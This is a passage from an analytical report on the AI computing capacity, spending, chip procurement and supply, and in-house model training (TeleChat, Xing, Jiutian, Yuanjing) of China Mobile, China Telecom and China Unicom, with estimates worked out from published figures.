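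The conversion also assumes that every chip delivers the same share of its peak. If H100s ran a job at an MFU of 40% and the Ascend chips ran it at 30%, China Telecom's fleet would do the work of about 54,000 H100s rather than 72,000. These percentages are only examples, but a gap of that size would change the estimate more than the rounding in the published totals.

A conversion is less meaningful for China Mobile, partly because so much of its fleet may be rented and the origin of its chips is uncertain. An article on Xueqiu, a Chinese website for investors, describes a company plan to pass 100 EFLOPS of "domestic" intelligent computing by 2028. China Mobile's total already exceeds that. If all its present chips were Chinese, it would have met the target two years early, so the total probably includes a good number of foreign ones. The target might instead cover only chips the company owns,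 and the article is weak evidence.

### How full the machines are

Like the totals, the carriers' occupancy figures measure slightly different things. China Mobile's "over 90%" applies to resources in service. It would exclude machines installed but not yet switched over to customers, so occupancy of the whole 112.7 EFLOPS could be lower. China Telecom reports 94% for intelligent computing directly after giving its own capacity of 70.8 EFLOPS, but does not say whether the 94% includes partners' machines.

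China Unicom's 74% is probably the share of its cabinets that customers or the carrier itself have filled, since the company's announcement gives it after the number of cabinets, in the same sentence. If so, it can't be ranked against the other two percentages, which are higher but are for AI accelerators.

If the 94% applies to China Telecom's own chips, about 4.2 EFLOPS was idle, the equivalent of roughly 13,000 910B chips. That is a little more than one ten-thousand-card cluster. Some of those chips would be under repair or between leases, and they are unlikely to all be in one building, so they would be of little use for a large project.

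The carriers' occupancy percentages do not separate chips used by paying customers from chips the carriers use themselves. A carrier that trains its own model on its own chips can presumably count them as occupied, but it could stop that work more easily than it could evict a paying customer.

If 26% of China Unicom's 1.15 million standard cabinets are vacant, the company has room for about 0.75 GW more equipment. Much of this space may be in older buildings that cannot cool dense AI servers, or in cities where few customers want it. Still, the vacancy suggests that China Unicom would probably run short of chips before floor space if it expanded suddenly.

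### How much of the power serves AI

China Telecom reported "total power capacity" of "nearly 8 GW" in its half-year results. Six months earlier, at the end of 2025, it reported "rack power capacity" of over 3.2 GW. The company cannot plausibly have more than doubled its data centers in that time, so the two figures probably measure different things. The larger one may include cooling, backup supplies or grid connections for buildings that are not yet fitted out, but China Telecom does not define it. The two figures therefore can't be used to measure growth.

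The carriers' results do not show how much of their power serves AI, but the chip conversion can be used to make a rough estimate. A 910B draws about 400 watts. At 1 kW per chip, which includes its share of the server, network and cooling, 221,000 chips would need about 0.22 GW. That is about 3% of China Telecom's 8 GW, or 7% of the 3.2 GW of rack power. On the same assumption, China Unicom's 45 EFLOPS would need about 0.14 GW, or 5% of the power of its cabinets. Even at 2 kW per chip, the AI chips in each carrier's own total would use only a small part of its power.

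AI's true share of the carriers' electricity is higher, because colocation customers' accelerators also use it. If Alibaba or ByteDance rented a hall from China Telecom and filled it with accelerators, AI's power use in the carrier's buildings could rise by hundreds of megawatts, but the 70.8 EFLOPS figure would not change.

The carriers' new construction is much more focused on AI than their existing capacity. China Telecom reports that cabinets above 100 kW accounted for over half of the power it added. An ordinary server cabinet needs only a few kilowatts, so these are almost certainly for accelerators. Most of the old capacity was built for websites, storage and ordinary cloud computing, and much of it would need new cooling and wiring to house them. The gigawatt figures therefore give some indication of how large the carriers' AI fleets might become, given time and chips, but very little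 of their current size.

### The carriers beside other operators

An industry ministry spokesman said at a press conference on 20 October 2026 that China had 2,592 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity at the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier, according to IT之家's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026). The three carriers' headline totals add up to less than 11% of that, even though they may include some capacity more than once.

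The share the carriers own is smaller. China Telecom's 70.8 EFLOPS plus the lowest estimate for China Mobile is about 104 EFLOPS, or 4% of the national total. With the highest estimate for China Mobile, and assuming that China Unicom owns every chip it counts, the sum is about 200 EFLOPS, or just under 8%. The carriers' figures are three months older than the ministry's, which makes their share look slightly too small. The ministry also doesn't give a number format for its figure or list what it includes, which creates more uncertainty than the time gap. If the ministry counted some chips at 8-bit speed, the carriers' real share would be higher, but the national figure would have to be greatly inflated for them to be the main holders of China's AI computing.

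China Mobile's computing total also seems to be growing more slowly than the country's. On a consistent definition, it rose 84% in the year to June 2026, while the national total rose 146% in the year to September. China Telecom's own fleet grew 54% in half a year, which would be about 137% over a full year at the same pace, close to the national rate.

The other nine tenths includes many computing centers built by local governments, as well as chips owned by central enterprises outside telecommunications. Bringing the three carriers under one command would not change who controls most of the country's AI computing, including a good deal that already belongs to some part of the state.

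Private companies' computing capacity is harder to measure because Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent do not publish running totals in EFLOPS as the carriers do. Outside estimates usually start from chip purchases. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. If all of them were H20s, each company's orders came to 34 EFLOPS, about half of what China Telecom owned in mid-2026. Those orders covered only one year and one supplier, and the chips also had fast memory, which is not counted in FLOPS. The estimate is now old and does not show how many chips either company owns today. Even so, it suggests that the carriers are unlikely to be far ahead of the largest private firms and may well be behind them.

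The biggest American operators were working at a larger scale even then. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would have computing equal to about 600,000 H100s by the end of that year. That is 593 EFLOPS at the H100's FP16 peak, more than twice the three carriers' combined headline total a year and a half later and about three times the most they could plausibly own. The figure was Meta's own forecast, and the comparison covers only arithmetic speed. But Meta was one of several American companies building at that scale, and it has had nearly two years to expand since.

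## How the computing is paid for and supplied with chips

China Mobile and China Telecom plan to spend less on infrastructure in 2026 than in 2025, but to put more of it into computing. Both finished the most expensive stage of building their 5G networks several years ago, which has freed money for data centers. According to Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026), China Telecom plans capital spending of RMB73 billion in 2026, down 9.2%. An AI-generated summary attached to the article puts computing at 35% of the budget, up from 25% in 2025, and traditional networks at 41%, down from 51%.

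China Mobile's 2026 budget is RMB136.6 billion, according to analysts at the brokerage Great Wall Securities, who cite the company's results presentation. The budget includes RMB37.8 billion for computing, 62% more than in 2025, and RMB79.2 billion for communications networks, a fifth less. China Unicom put 37% of its first-half spending into computing, and the amount was over 80% higher than a year earlier.

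| Capital spending, RMB billion | China Mobile | China Telecom | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2025 | 150.9 | 80.4 | about 55 (plan) |
| Computing, 2025 | about 23 | about 20 | – |
| Total, 2026 | 136.6 (plan) | 73 (plan) | 24.1 (first half) |
| Computing, 2026 | 37.8 (plan) | about 25.6 (plan) | about 8.9 (first half) |

China Mobile had planned to spend RMB37.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025). The 62% growth rate for 2026 suggests that it spent about RMB14 billion less, although its total capital spending was almost exactly as planned. A change of definition may explain part of the gap, since China Mobile now budgets separately for its "AI network", but that budget is only RMB8.9 billion in 2026. A shortage of chips is another possible reason. The US government stopped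 sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, and after it allowed them again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. If shortages caused the gap, the 62% rise only returns computing spending to the level that China Mobile had planned for 2025.

If China Unicom keeps up its first-half pace, the three carriers will spend about RMB81 billion (roughly $12 billion) on computing in 2026. Accelerators account for only part of this. The budgets probably also cover buildings, power equipment, cooling and ordinary servers.

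### How a carrier buys servers

The carriers buy most of their servers through centralized procurement. Each carrier's headquarters adds up what its subsidiaries need, divides the order into lots and publishes a tender. Suppliers bid for each lot separately, and several can share the same lot. The subsidiaries then order from the winners at the agreed prices. This lowers prices and lets headquarters decide which types of chip the whole company will install.

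China Mobile's 2025–26 tender for AI inference servers was split into six lots worth more than RMB5 billion in total. Wallstreetcn reports that four of them, worth over RMB1.7 billion, were for machines in the "CUDA ecosystem". CUDA is the software programmers use to run their work on Nvidia's chips. The other two lots, worth about RMB3.4 billion, were for machines that use CANN, Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips. China Mobile could therefore reserve about two thirds of the order for Huawei's chips by specifying the software, without naming a supplier.

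The winners were server makers rather than chip designers. ZTE won about RMB885 million of the CUDA lots, H3C RMB548 million and Inspur RMB297 million. In the CANN lots, Henan Kunlun won about RMB837 million, Huakun Zhenyu RMB668 million and Yangtze Computing RMB597 million, which leaves about RMB1.3 billion for other Ascend server makers. The bidders for the CANN lots can compete on assembly and service, but they all use Huawei's chips, and Huawei largely sets the price of those chips, which are the most expensive part.

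Several Chinese designers make chips that can run software written for CUDA with few changes, so the CUDA lots need not have gone to Nvidia. Chinese press reports in August 2025 said that servers with chips from Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit, made up more than RMB1 billion of China Mobile's order, mostly in these lots. If so, Chinese chips accounted for at least 85% of the tender by value.

China Unicom's 2025 tender was for 87,000 general-purpose servers with a budget of RMB7.96 billion before tax. Wallstreetcn reports that over 90% were "domestic computing power servers". That figure says little about AI accelerators, because a general-purpose server runs on ordinary processors. The price confirms this:

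RMB7.96 billion ÷ 87,000 servers ≈ RMB91,500 per server

In its tender for 2024–25, China Mobile ordered nearly 8,000 training servers from makers that use Huawei's Ascend chips, for about RMB19 billion, according to Chinese trade reports at the time. That is about RMB2.4 million per server, or about RMB300,000 per accelerator if each server holds eight. The per-accelerator figure includes a share of the rest of the server but not the data centre that houses it.

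### Why most new chips are Chinese

These tenders suggest that Chinese designs now make up well over two thirds of the accelerators the carriers buy, though China Mobile's tenders may not be typical of those of the other two carriers. The Chinese share of the carriers' existing fleets is probably lower because those include older Nvidia chips.

Official rules partly explain this. The guidance that Reuters reported requires data centers that receive state funds to use only Chinese AI chips. It is less clear whether the guidance applies to data centers that carriers pay for from their own revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that officials had told the carriers to remove foreign processors from the core of their networks by 2027. That order mainly concerned ordinary processors from Intel and AMD, so it explains China Unicom's server tender better than the AI tenders.

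Even without such rules, the carriers would have to buy many Chinese chips because American export controls keep them from buying Nvidia's best products. The controls also limit the Chinese alternatives, because Huawei cannot use the most advanced foreign chip factories and depends on a few production lines in China, where more chips come out defective.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. The 24.8 EFLOPS that China Telecom added in the first half of 2026 would take about 31,000 910Cs, or a tenth of what Huawei would make in six months under that plan. One carrier can therefore use a noticeable share of Huawei's output, even though its computing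 capacity is a small part of the national total.

Memory may limit production even more than processors do. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that it can read data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese companies then had to rely on stockpiles and new domestic production. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. Each Huawei 910C needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips, less than half the number Huawei reportedly plans to make. Huawei has announced its own memory, which could narrow the gap if it can produce enough.

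### Stakes in chip makers

China Telecom says it has been speeding up its investment in AI, both directly and through funds. It names Moore Threads and MetaX, two Chinese AI chip designers, among the companies it works with. The wording implies that China Telecom has invested in them, but the company does not give the size of any stake or mention priority in chip supply.

Moore Threads is also too small to meet much of a carrier's demand. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) reports first-half revenue of RMB1.736 billion, more than in all of 2025. If China Telecom spent 35% of its first-half capital budget of RMB32.4 billion on computing, it spent about RMB11.3 billion. Buying everything Moore Threads sold would have used only 15% of that.

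An investor in a chip designer may still get early samples for its engineers and help adapt software to new chips, which is useful to China Telecom because its Xirang platform supports more than 20 types of chip. But Moore Threads and MetaX do not own factories. They have to compete with Huawei and others for production capacity and memory, and a shareholder can do little to help them secure either.

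### Falling profits and large dividends

Profits fell at all three carriers in the first half of 2026. China Mobile's profit fell 6.3% to RMB78.9 billion, and China Unicom's fell 34.6% to RMB9.5 billion. China Telecom's profit fell 14.9% to RMB19.6 billion, and the company cut its interim dividend by 11.4%, according to The Standard (2026).

Much of the decline came from a change in value-added tax. On 1 January 2026 the government moved mobile data, text messages and broadband from a category with a 6% rate to one with a 9% rate. Carriers report revenue without the tax, so they receive less from a customer whose bill stays the same:

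revenue from a RMB100 bill at 6%: 100 ÷ 1.06 = RMB94.34

revenue from a RMB100 bill at 9%: 100 ÷ 1.09 = RMB91.74

The carrier loses about 2.8% of the revenue, and its costs do not fall. China Mobile reported RMB260.5 billion of revenue from these services in the half-year. If the new tax rate applied to all of it, the change cost the company about RMB7.4 billion, or 60% of the RMB12.3 billion fall in its operating profit. China Mobile says its net profit would have grown without the tax change. This is plausible, but the company also made RMB4.1 billion more from financial investments than a year earlier, so its telephone business was weaker than its statement implies.

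China Unicom also blamed the timing of employee benefits. It expected the decline to narrow considerably over the full year, but told investors not to treat this forecast as a commitment.

The carriers spend more on dividends than on AI. China Mobile set dividends of RMB103.5 billion for 2025, or 75% of its profit. That is more than the RMB82.0 billion of cash it had left after capital spending, and almost three times its computing budget for 2026. Cutting the dividend could pay for more chips, but it would reduce income for private shareholders as well as the state, and the company has told shareholders to expect a stable or rising payout ratio.

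About RMB71 billion of China Mobile's 2025 dividend goes to its state parent, CMCC. CMCC placed a net RMB15.8 billion of short-term deposits with the listed group in the first half of 2026, so it does not seem to need all of its cash immediately. Most of the dividend therefore stays under state control, and CMCC could spend some of it on computing.

### Cash, debt and a patient owner

The carriers' cash flow looks much healthier than their profits. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile's operations generated RMB114.9 billion in cash, up 37%, and China Unicom's generated RMB32.9 billion, up 13.6%. China Telecom had RMB28.9 billion left after capital spending, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

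China Mobile's RMB31 billion rise in operating cash flow will be hard to repeat. The company reduced its unpaid bills to suppliers by almost RMB40 billion in the first half of 2025, but by only about RMB5.5 billion in the first half of 2026. That difference of RMB34 billion is larger than the rise. Excluding changes in working capital, the business still generated RMB187 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, less than a year earlier.

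Debt does not seriously constrain China Mobile or China Telecom. China Mobile had RMB9.4 billion of borrowings at the end of June, against assets of RMB2,157 billion. It also held RMB394 billion in financial investments, mostly wealth management products, and RMB223 billion in cash and bank deposits. Some of that cash came from CMCC's deposits, and the company needs some to run the business, but it could pay for several years of computing at its present budget without borrowing. China Telecom's debts, excluding leases, were RMB8.5 billion.

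The state, as the main owner, can accept returns that private investors would reject. The carriers built rural networks and then 5G partly because the government wanted them, before it was clear that customers would pay enough to justify the cost. If China Mobile returned to its 2022 level of capital spending, about RMB185 billion, it would spend almost RMB50 billion a year more than it plans to in 2026. The company calls its capital budget flexible and says it will increase spending as its business requires.

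SASAC still grades the carriers' chairmen partly on profit, so a chairman who wanted to double AI spending would probably wait for a clear order from the Party's leaders.

### What a very large cluster would cost

China's largest private technology companies have bigger AI budgets than the carriers. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least RMB380 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about RMB127 billion a year. That is about 1.5 times the three carriers' combined computing budget for 2026. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned RMB160 billion of capital spending for 2026, including RMB85 billion for AI processors. The processor spending alone would slightly exceed the carriers' combined computing budget. Tencent's total capital spending was about RMB77 billion in 2024.

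American companies spend much more. Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, or roughly RMB500 billion, six times the carriers' combined computing budget for 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than Meta. Some of this money goes into buildings and ordinary servers, but the gap is too large for accounting differences to explain.

A ten-thousand-card cluster is well within a carrier's means. At RMB300,000 per accelerator, its servers cost about RMB3 billion, or 8% of China Mobile's computing budget for 2026 and 12% of China Telecom's. Competing with the leading laboratories would take far more. One possible benchmark is the cluster of about 100,000 H100s that the American company xAI built in Memphis in 2024, though the largest clusters are now considerably bigger. Its peak speed was 98.9 EFLOPS. Matching that with Ascend 910Bs at China Mobile's 2024 tender price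 would cost:

98.9 EFLOPS ÷ 320 TFLOPS per chip ≈ 309,000 chips

309,000 chips × RMB300,000 ≈ RMB93 billion

Prices have probably fallen since that tender. China Telecom added 24.8 EFLOPS in a half-year when it spent perhaps RMB11.3 billion on computing, or about RMB0.46 billion per EFLOPS. At that rate, the cluster would cost about RMB45 billion. That estimate could be too low, because China Telecom may have paid for some of the chips in earlier periods.

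The cluster's estimated cost of RMB45–93 billion is 33–68% of China Mobile's entire capital budget for 2026, or 62–127% of China Telecom's. Paying for it from computing budgets alone would take China Mobile 1.2–2.5 years and China Telecom 1.8–3.6 years, leaving no money for other computing purchases during that time. These estimates also assume that Chinese chips would turn as much of their peak speed into useful work as the H100s did.

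China Mobile's financial investments could cover even the higher price about four times over. Getting the chips would be harder. With Huawei's newer 910C, the cluster would need about 124,000 accelerators, about a fifth of the 600,000 that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. If memory supply limited production to 250,000, the cluster would need about half of them, leaving the other carriers, local governments and private companies to share the rest.

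## The models the carriers train on Chinese chips

China Telecom has trained its own models on clusters of about 8,000 Ascend chips since 2024, so at least one carrier has used a cluster of close to ten thousand cards for a single job. Its engineers have published efficiency figures and failure counts from this work. China Mobile and China Unicom also have model families, but much less is known about how those were trained.

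### From 640 Nvidia chips to 8,000 Ascend chips

China Telecom trained its first TeleChat models on 640 Nvidia A100s. It trained TeleChat2 on about 8,000 Ascend chips at its cloud arm's computing center in Shanghai, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company's AI research institute, TeleAI. Based on the usual peak figures for the chips, the new cluster had a peak speed of about 2.6 EFLOPS, nearly thirteen times that of the old one.

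The largest TeleChat2 model has 115 billion parameters. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of them to process each token. It was trained on 10 trillion tokens, compared with 3 trillion for its predecessor.

A model of this size does not fit on one Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB of memory. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 230 GB. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also have to store the latest correction to each parameter and running averages of earlier corrections. That comes to 1.84 TB, which requires at least 29 chips, not counting memory for the text itself.

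The engineers split the work in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, eight chips each hold a slice of every large matrix in a layer and exchange partial results many times per layer. In pipeline parallelism, the model's 96 layers are in eight consecutive stages, each on its own group of eight chips, and text passes from one stage to the next. Those 64 chips hold one complete copy of the model. In data parallelism, many copies read different text and combine their corrections after every step. The largest configuration for which Wang and colleagues give figures had 96 copies:

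8 (tensor) × 8 (pipeline) × 96 (data) = 6,144 chips

Pipelines waste time because the later stages have nothing to do until the first text reaches them, and the early stages run out of work first. With p stages and m pieces of text per step, the idle share is:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

In the 6,144-chip configuration, each copy handled eight sequences per step. If it processed them one at a time, the chips would have been idle 47% of the time (7/15). The engineers reduced this by giving each stage three separate groups of layers instead of one block, so that text reached every stage sooner. In theory that lowers the idle share to about 23%, but the chips have to communicate more.

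Adding chips makes the problem worse. Very large batches of text can harm learning, so the engineers kept each step to between 4 and 8 million tokens. With that limit, more copies of the model means that each copy gets fewer sequences and spends a larger share of its time waiting. Even so, MFU fell only slightly as the cluster grew, measuring 36.3% on 512 chips, 33.8% on 4,096 and 34.1% on 6,144.

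Meta reported an MFU of 38–43% for its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Huawei reported more than 50% in 2025 for Pangu Ultra, its dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips. Pangu Ultra is the more useful comparison because it is similar in size to TeleChat2, so much of the gap between those two probably came from software and tuning rather than the chips. China Telecom could therefore train more efficiently on its existing machines.

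### Making different chips agree

The same training program can give slightly different results on different chips, because computers round numbers and the sum of many rounded numbers depends on the order in which the chip adds them. TeleChat2-115B needed more than 1.6 million training steps of about 6 million tokens each, so even a small systematic error could have built up and damaged the model.

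*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the next generation of models, describes how the team looks for such errors. They first run each basic operation on an ordinary processor at higher precision and use the result as a reference. The error they allow depends on how many additions the operation has. For 32-bit numbers, it is 0.0001 for fewer than 2,000 additions and 0.008 for 200,000.

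They then train a tiny model on a single chip of each type and compare the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. If the results match, they add chips, parameters and forms of parallelism until a difference appears. They then compare the intermediate numbers from the two systems to find where the difference begins.

In tests before one training run on thousands of devices, the loss matched between software frameworks at first, but the corrections to the parameters did not. The engineers traced this to differences in how the frameworks applied weight decay, which slightly shrinks the parameters at each step. They fixed the problem before the full run began. They run similar checks whenever they change how they split a model across devices, because a wrongly scaled correction can look like an ordinary rounding difference.

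Ascend chips slow their clocks to save power when they run a long series of very short operations. Training TeleChat3, a mixture-of-experts model, involves many such operations, so the chips kept slowing down during the run. A change to the firmware, the software built into the chip, raised throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 devices. An ordinary customer probably could not have made that change without Huawei's help.

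### Failures

One broken part can stop the whole training run, so the engineers regularly save the model's state and restart from the latest save after a failure.

Wang and colleagues counted 184 hardware failures while pre-training TeleChat2. Optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for the cables between servers, caused 19% of them, and the high-bandwidth memory on the accelerators caused 18%. Network processors and ordinary memory each caused about 8%, and the computing cores of the AI chips caused only 3%. Nearly a third were labelled "others".

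The mean time between core hardware failures was four days, and the longest was 21 days. The longest uninterrupted training session lasted 12 days (288 hours). At one core hardware failure every four days, the 184 failures would have taken about two years, so most of them either did not involve core hardware or happened before the cluster became stable. Since the longest session was much shorter than the longest gap between core hardware failures, something else must also have interrupted training, perhaps software faults or planned maintenance.

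Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta counted interruptions of every kind, so the figure doesn't show that Ascend clusters are more reliable. MIIT's target of 30 days of stable operation on a ten-thousand-card cluster is perhaps a better benchmark, and TeleChat2's longest session lasted less than half that time.

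Wang and colleagues acknowledge that three unsolved problems slowed restarts. Error codes were hard to interpret, engineers struggled to find the machine where a chain of failures had started, and they could not properly monitor the shared storage.

### How much computing the models took

The formula for training work gives the effort behind TeleChat2-115B:

6 × 115 × 10^9 parameters × 10 × 10^12 tokens = 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

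If the whole run had used 6,144 chips with a peak of 320 TFLOPS each at an MFU of 34.1%, it would have taken:

6.9 × 10^24 ÷ (6,144 × 320 × 10^12 × 0.341) ≈ 1.03 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 119 days

This leaves out restarts, and some of the training may have used fewer chips. Training a smaller TeleChat2 with 35 billion parameters on the same amount of text took another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

TeleChat3-105B, the flagship of the next generation, needed much less computing because it uses only 4.7 billion of its 105 billion parameters for each token. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) reports that the TeleChat3 models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, using Ascend 910B chips in Shanghai's Lingang district.

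6 × 4.7 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a sixteenth of the computing used for TeleChat2-115B, and the 6,144 chips could have done it in about a week at the same MFU. A dense TeleChat3 model with 36 billion parameters was released alongside the flagship. If this smaller model was trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, it took nearly eight times as much computing as the flagship.

The table compares these models with others. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models. The other figures come from applying the formula to the model sizes and token counts that the developers published.

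| Model | Date | Active parameters | Tokens | Training effort (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat3-105B | late 2025 | 4.7 billion | 15 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 |
| TeleChat3-36B | late 2025 | 36 billion | 15 trillion | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| TeleChat2-115B | September 2024 | 115 billion | 10 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 |
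| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | – | – | about 5 × 10^26 |

Training Grok 4 took about 70 times as much computing as training TeleChat2-115B, and the largest runs have probably grown since Epoch AI made its estimate. But TeleChat2's training run was large for a Chinese model of 2024. It used twice as much computing as DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, so a shortage of computing doesn't explain TeleChat2's weaker results well.

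### What became of the trillion-parameter model

Liu and colleagues list TeleChat3 models with 105 billion, 438 billion and 1,119 billion parameters. They report successfully training models end to end, up to the trillion-parameter model, which used 8,192 devices.

Training this model took less compute than its size suggests, because each token uses only eight of its 384 experts, plus one that all tokens share. The published dimensions imply about 36 billion active parameters, if its attention layers have the same proportions as DeepSeek's. The same method gives 4.7 billion for TeleChat3-105B, which matches the published figure. Training on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the compute used for TeleChat2-115B.

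China Telecom says it has released the TeleChat3 models openly, but the release described by RCR Wireless names only the 105-billion-parameter and 36-billion-parameter versions. Liu and colleagues give neither test scores nor the number of training tokens for the largest model, so it is unclear whether China Telecom trained it fully or only long enough to show that the system worked. In November 2026 the company's engineers wrote that they were "currently training trillion-parameter models", which makes it less likely that the largest TeleChat3 model was a finished product.

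### How good the models are

Almost all the scores for TeleChat come from its developers. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering.

| Model | Type | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
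| TeleChat2-115B | direct answers | 72.0 | 79.25 |
| TeleChat2.5-115B | direct answers | 87.0 | 80.93 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | direct answers | 75.0 | 80.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | direct answers | 82.0 | 83.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | direct answers | 90.2 | 86.10 |
| T1-115B (China Telecom) | reasoning | 94.0 | 80.15 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | reasoning | 90.0 | 79.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 97.2 | 83.70 |

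Wang and colleagues emphasise that T1 beat OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o. But o1-mini was ten months old when they published in July 2025, and OpenAI had released a much stronger successor, o3, that April. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, beat T1 on all four tests in the paper. TeleChat2.5 beat DeepSeek-V3 on only one of the four, a test of how well models call outside software tools.

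Even some of the favorable comparisons are doubtful. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TeleAI measured 90.3 for its TeleChat2-115B base model and 76.5 for Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba had reported 91.5 for the same Qwen model. The two teams probably set up the test differently, but TeleChat2's lead of about 14 points disappears if Alibaba's figure is used. In TeleAI's own tests, the Qwen model scored higher on programming and on harder general knowledge questions (63.8 against 53.2 on MMLU-Pro).

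TeleChat3 did not clearly close the gap. It trailed OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on several benchmarks in China Telecom's own scores, according to Crypto News Navigator, a weak source that reposts news. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released in August 2025, has total and active parameter counts close to those of TeleChat3-105B. RCR Wireless noted in January 2026 that TeleChat3 had no third-party evaluations.

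### Xing 4 and the move to newer chips

In 2026 China Telecom continued the TeleChat line under the name Xing. *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and a context window of a million tokens. China Telecom pre-trained it on 8,192 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips, part of a larger production cluster. The 8,192 chips have a combined peak of about 6.5 EFLOPS. If China Telecom owns them, they made up about 9% of its own fleet in mid-2026.

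The engineers designed the model to suit the 910C, which is fast at multiplying large matrices but relatively slow at simpler element-by-element arithmetic and at reading its memory. They chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which gave the chip larger matrices to multiply and fewer small tasks between them. This raised training throughput by about 10%.

They also dropped the pipeline. Instead of assigning each chip a fixed set of layers, they store slices of every layer on chips that share a very fast local network, and assemble each layer just before they need it. On a 1,024-chip test cluster, the time per step fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. Each step covered 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens, about 4.2 million in total, so the cluster processed roughly 132,000 tokens per second. This is less than 5% of the cluster's peak speed by the 6 FLOP rule, whichever Ascend chip it used. The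 rule leaves out most of the work of relating distant parts of a long text, which can be very large at this length. The result can't be compared with TeleChat2's MFU, but it does show how much long texts slow training.

Small delays also matter more on a bigger machine, because with more chips it is more likely that at least one is late and holds up the rest. When the engineers reserved particular processor cores for training and moved background tasks elsewhere, throughput rose by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192.

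*TeleChat to Xing4* uses familiar mathematics and programming tests only to measure how quickly the model produces text, so it does not show how good the model is. Some of the largest speed gains, including a 4.68-fold increase in how fast the model reads long inputs, come from a Huawei simulator, and the engineers acknowledge that real systems may do worse.

China Telecom released the weights of this model as Xing4.1-Preview in November 2026. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) cautions that the company's description of the model's uses is not an independent performance test. Such tests should be fairly easy to run without Huawei's software, because the weights are also available for PyTorch, the framework that most AI researchers use (*Китай обучил ИИ-модель на 285 млрд параметров с помощью 8192 собственных ускорителей*, 2026).

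### Jiutian and Yuanjing

The evidence for China Mobile's Jiutian is much thinner. Its best-documented large version has 35 billion parameters. In a paper from October 2025 on a safety-focused variant, JT-Safe-35B, China Mobile's researchers gave a total of 6.2 trillion training tokens. If the model is dense, that implies:

6 × 35 × 10^9 × 6.2 × 10^12 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a fifth of the effort for TeleChat2-115B. The researchers started the variant from an earlier version of their own base model, which suggests that China Mobile trained the base from scratch rather than adapting someone else's. They reported that the variant beat a Qwen model of similar size by an average of 1.79% on tests of safety and trustworthiness. This result is self-reported and is weak evidence of general ability.

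Jiutian 4.1 is a newer version, but it is harder to establish its size, which chips it was trained on, and whether it was trained from scratch. China Mobile has bought thousands of Ascend training servers and could easily have used them for Jiutian, but the purchases don't show that it did. The company certainly has the equipment for a training run as large as China Telecom's, but it is uncertain whether it has done one.

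China Unicom's Yuanjing family has included models of up to about 70 billion parameters. In 2024 the company released Chinese-language versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which it made by training Meta's finished models further. Further training is a sensible and inexpensive way to serve Chinese customers, but it needs only a small fraction of the computing that Meta used. Little public evidence exists about which chips Yuanjing uses or how it performs in independent tests, so it adds almost nothing to the case that China Unicom could train a very large model itself.

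### Huawei's engineers

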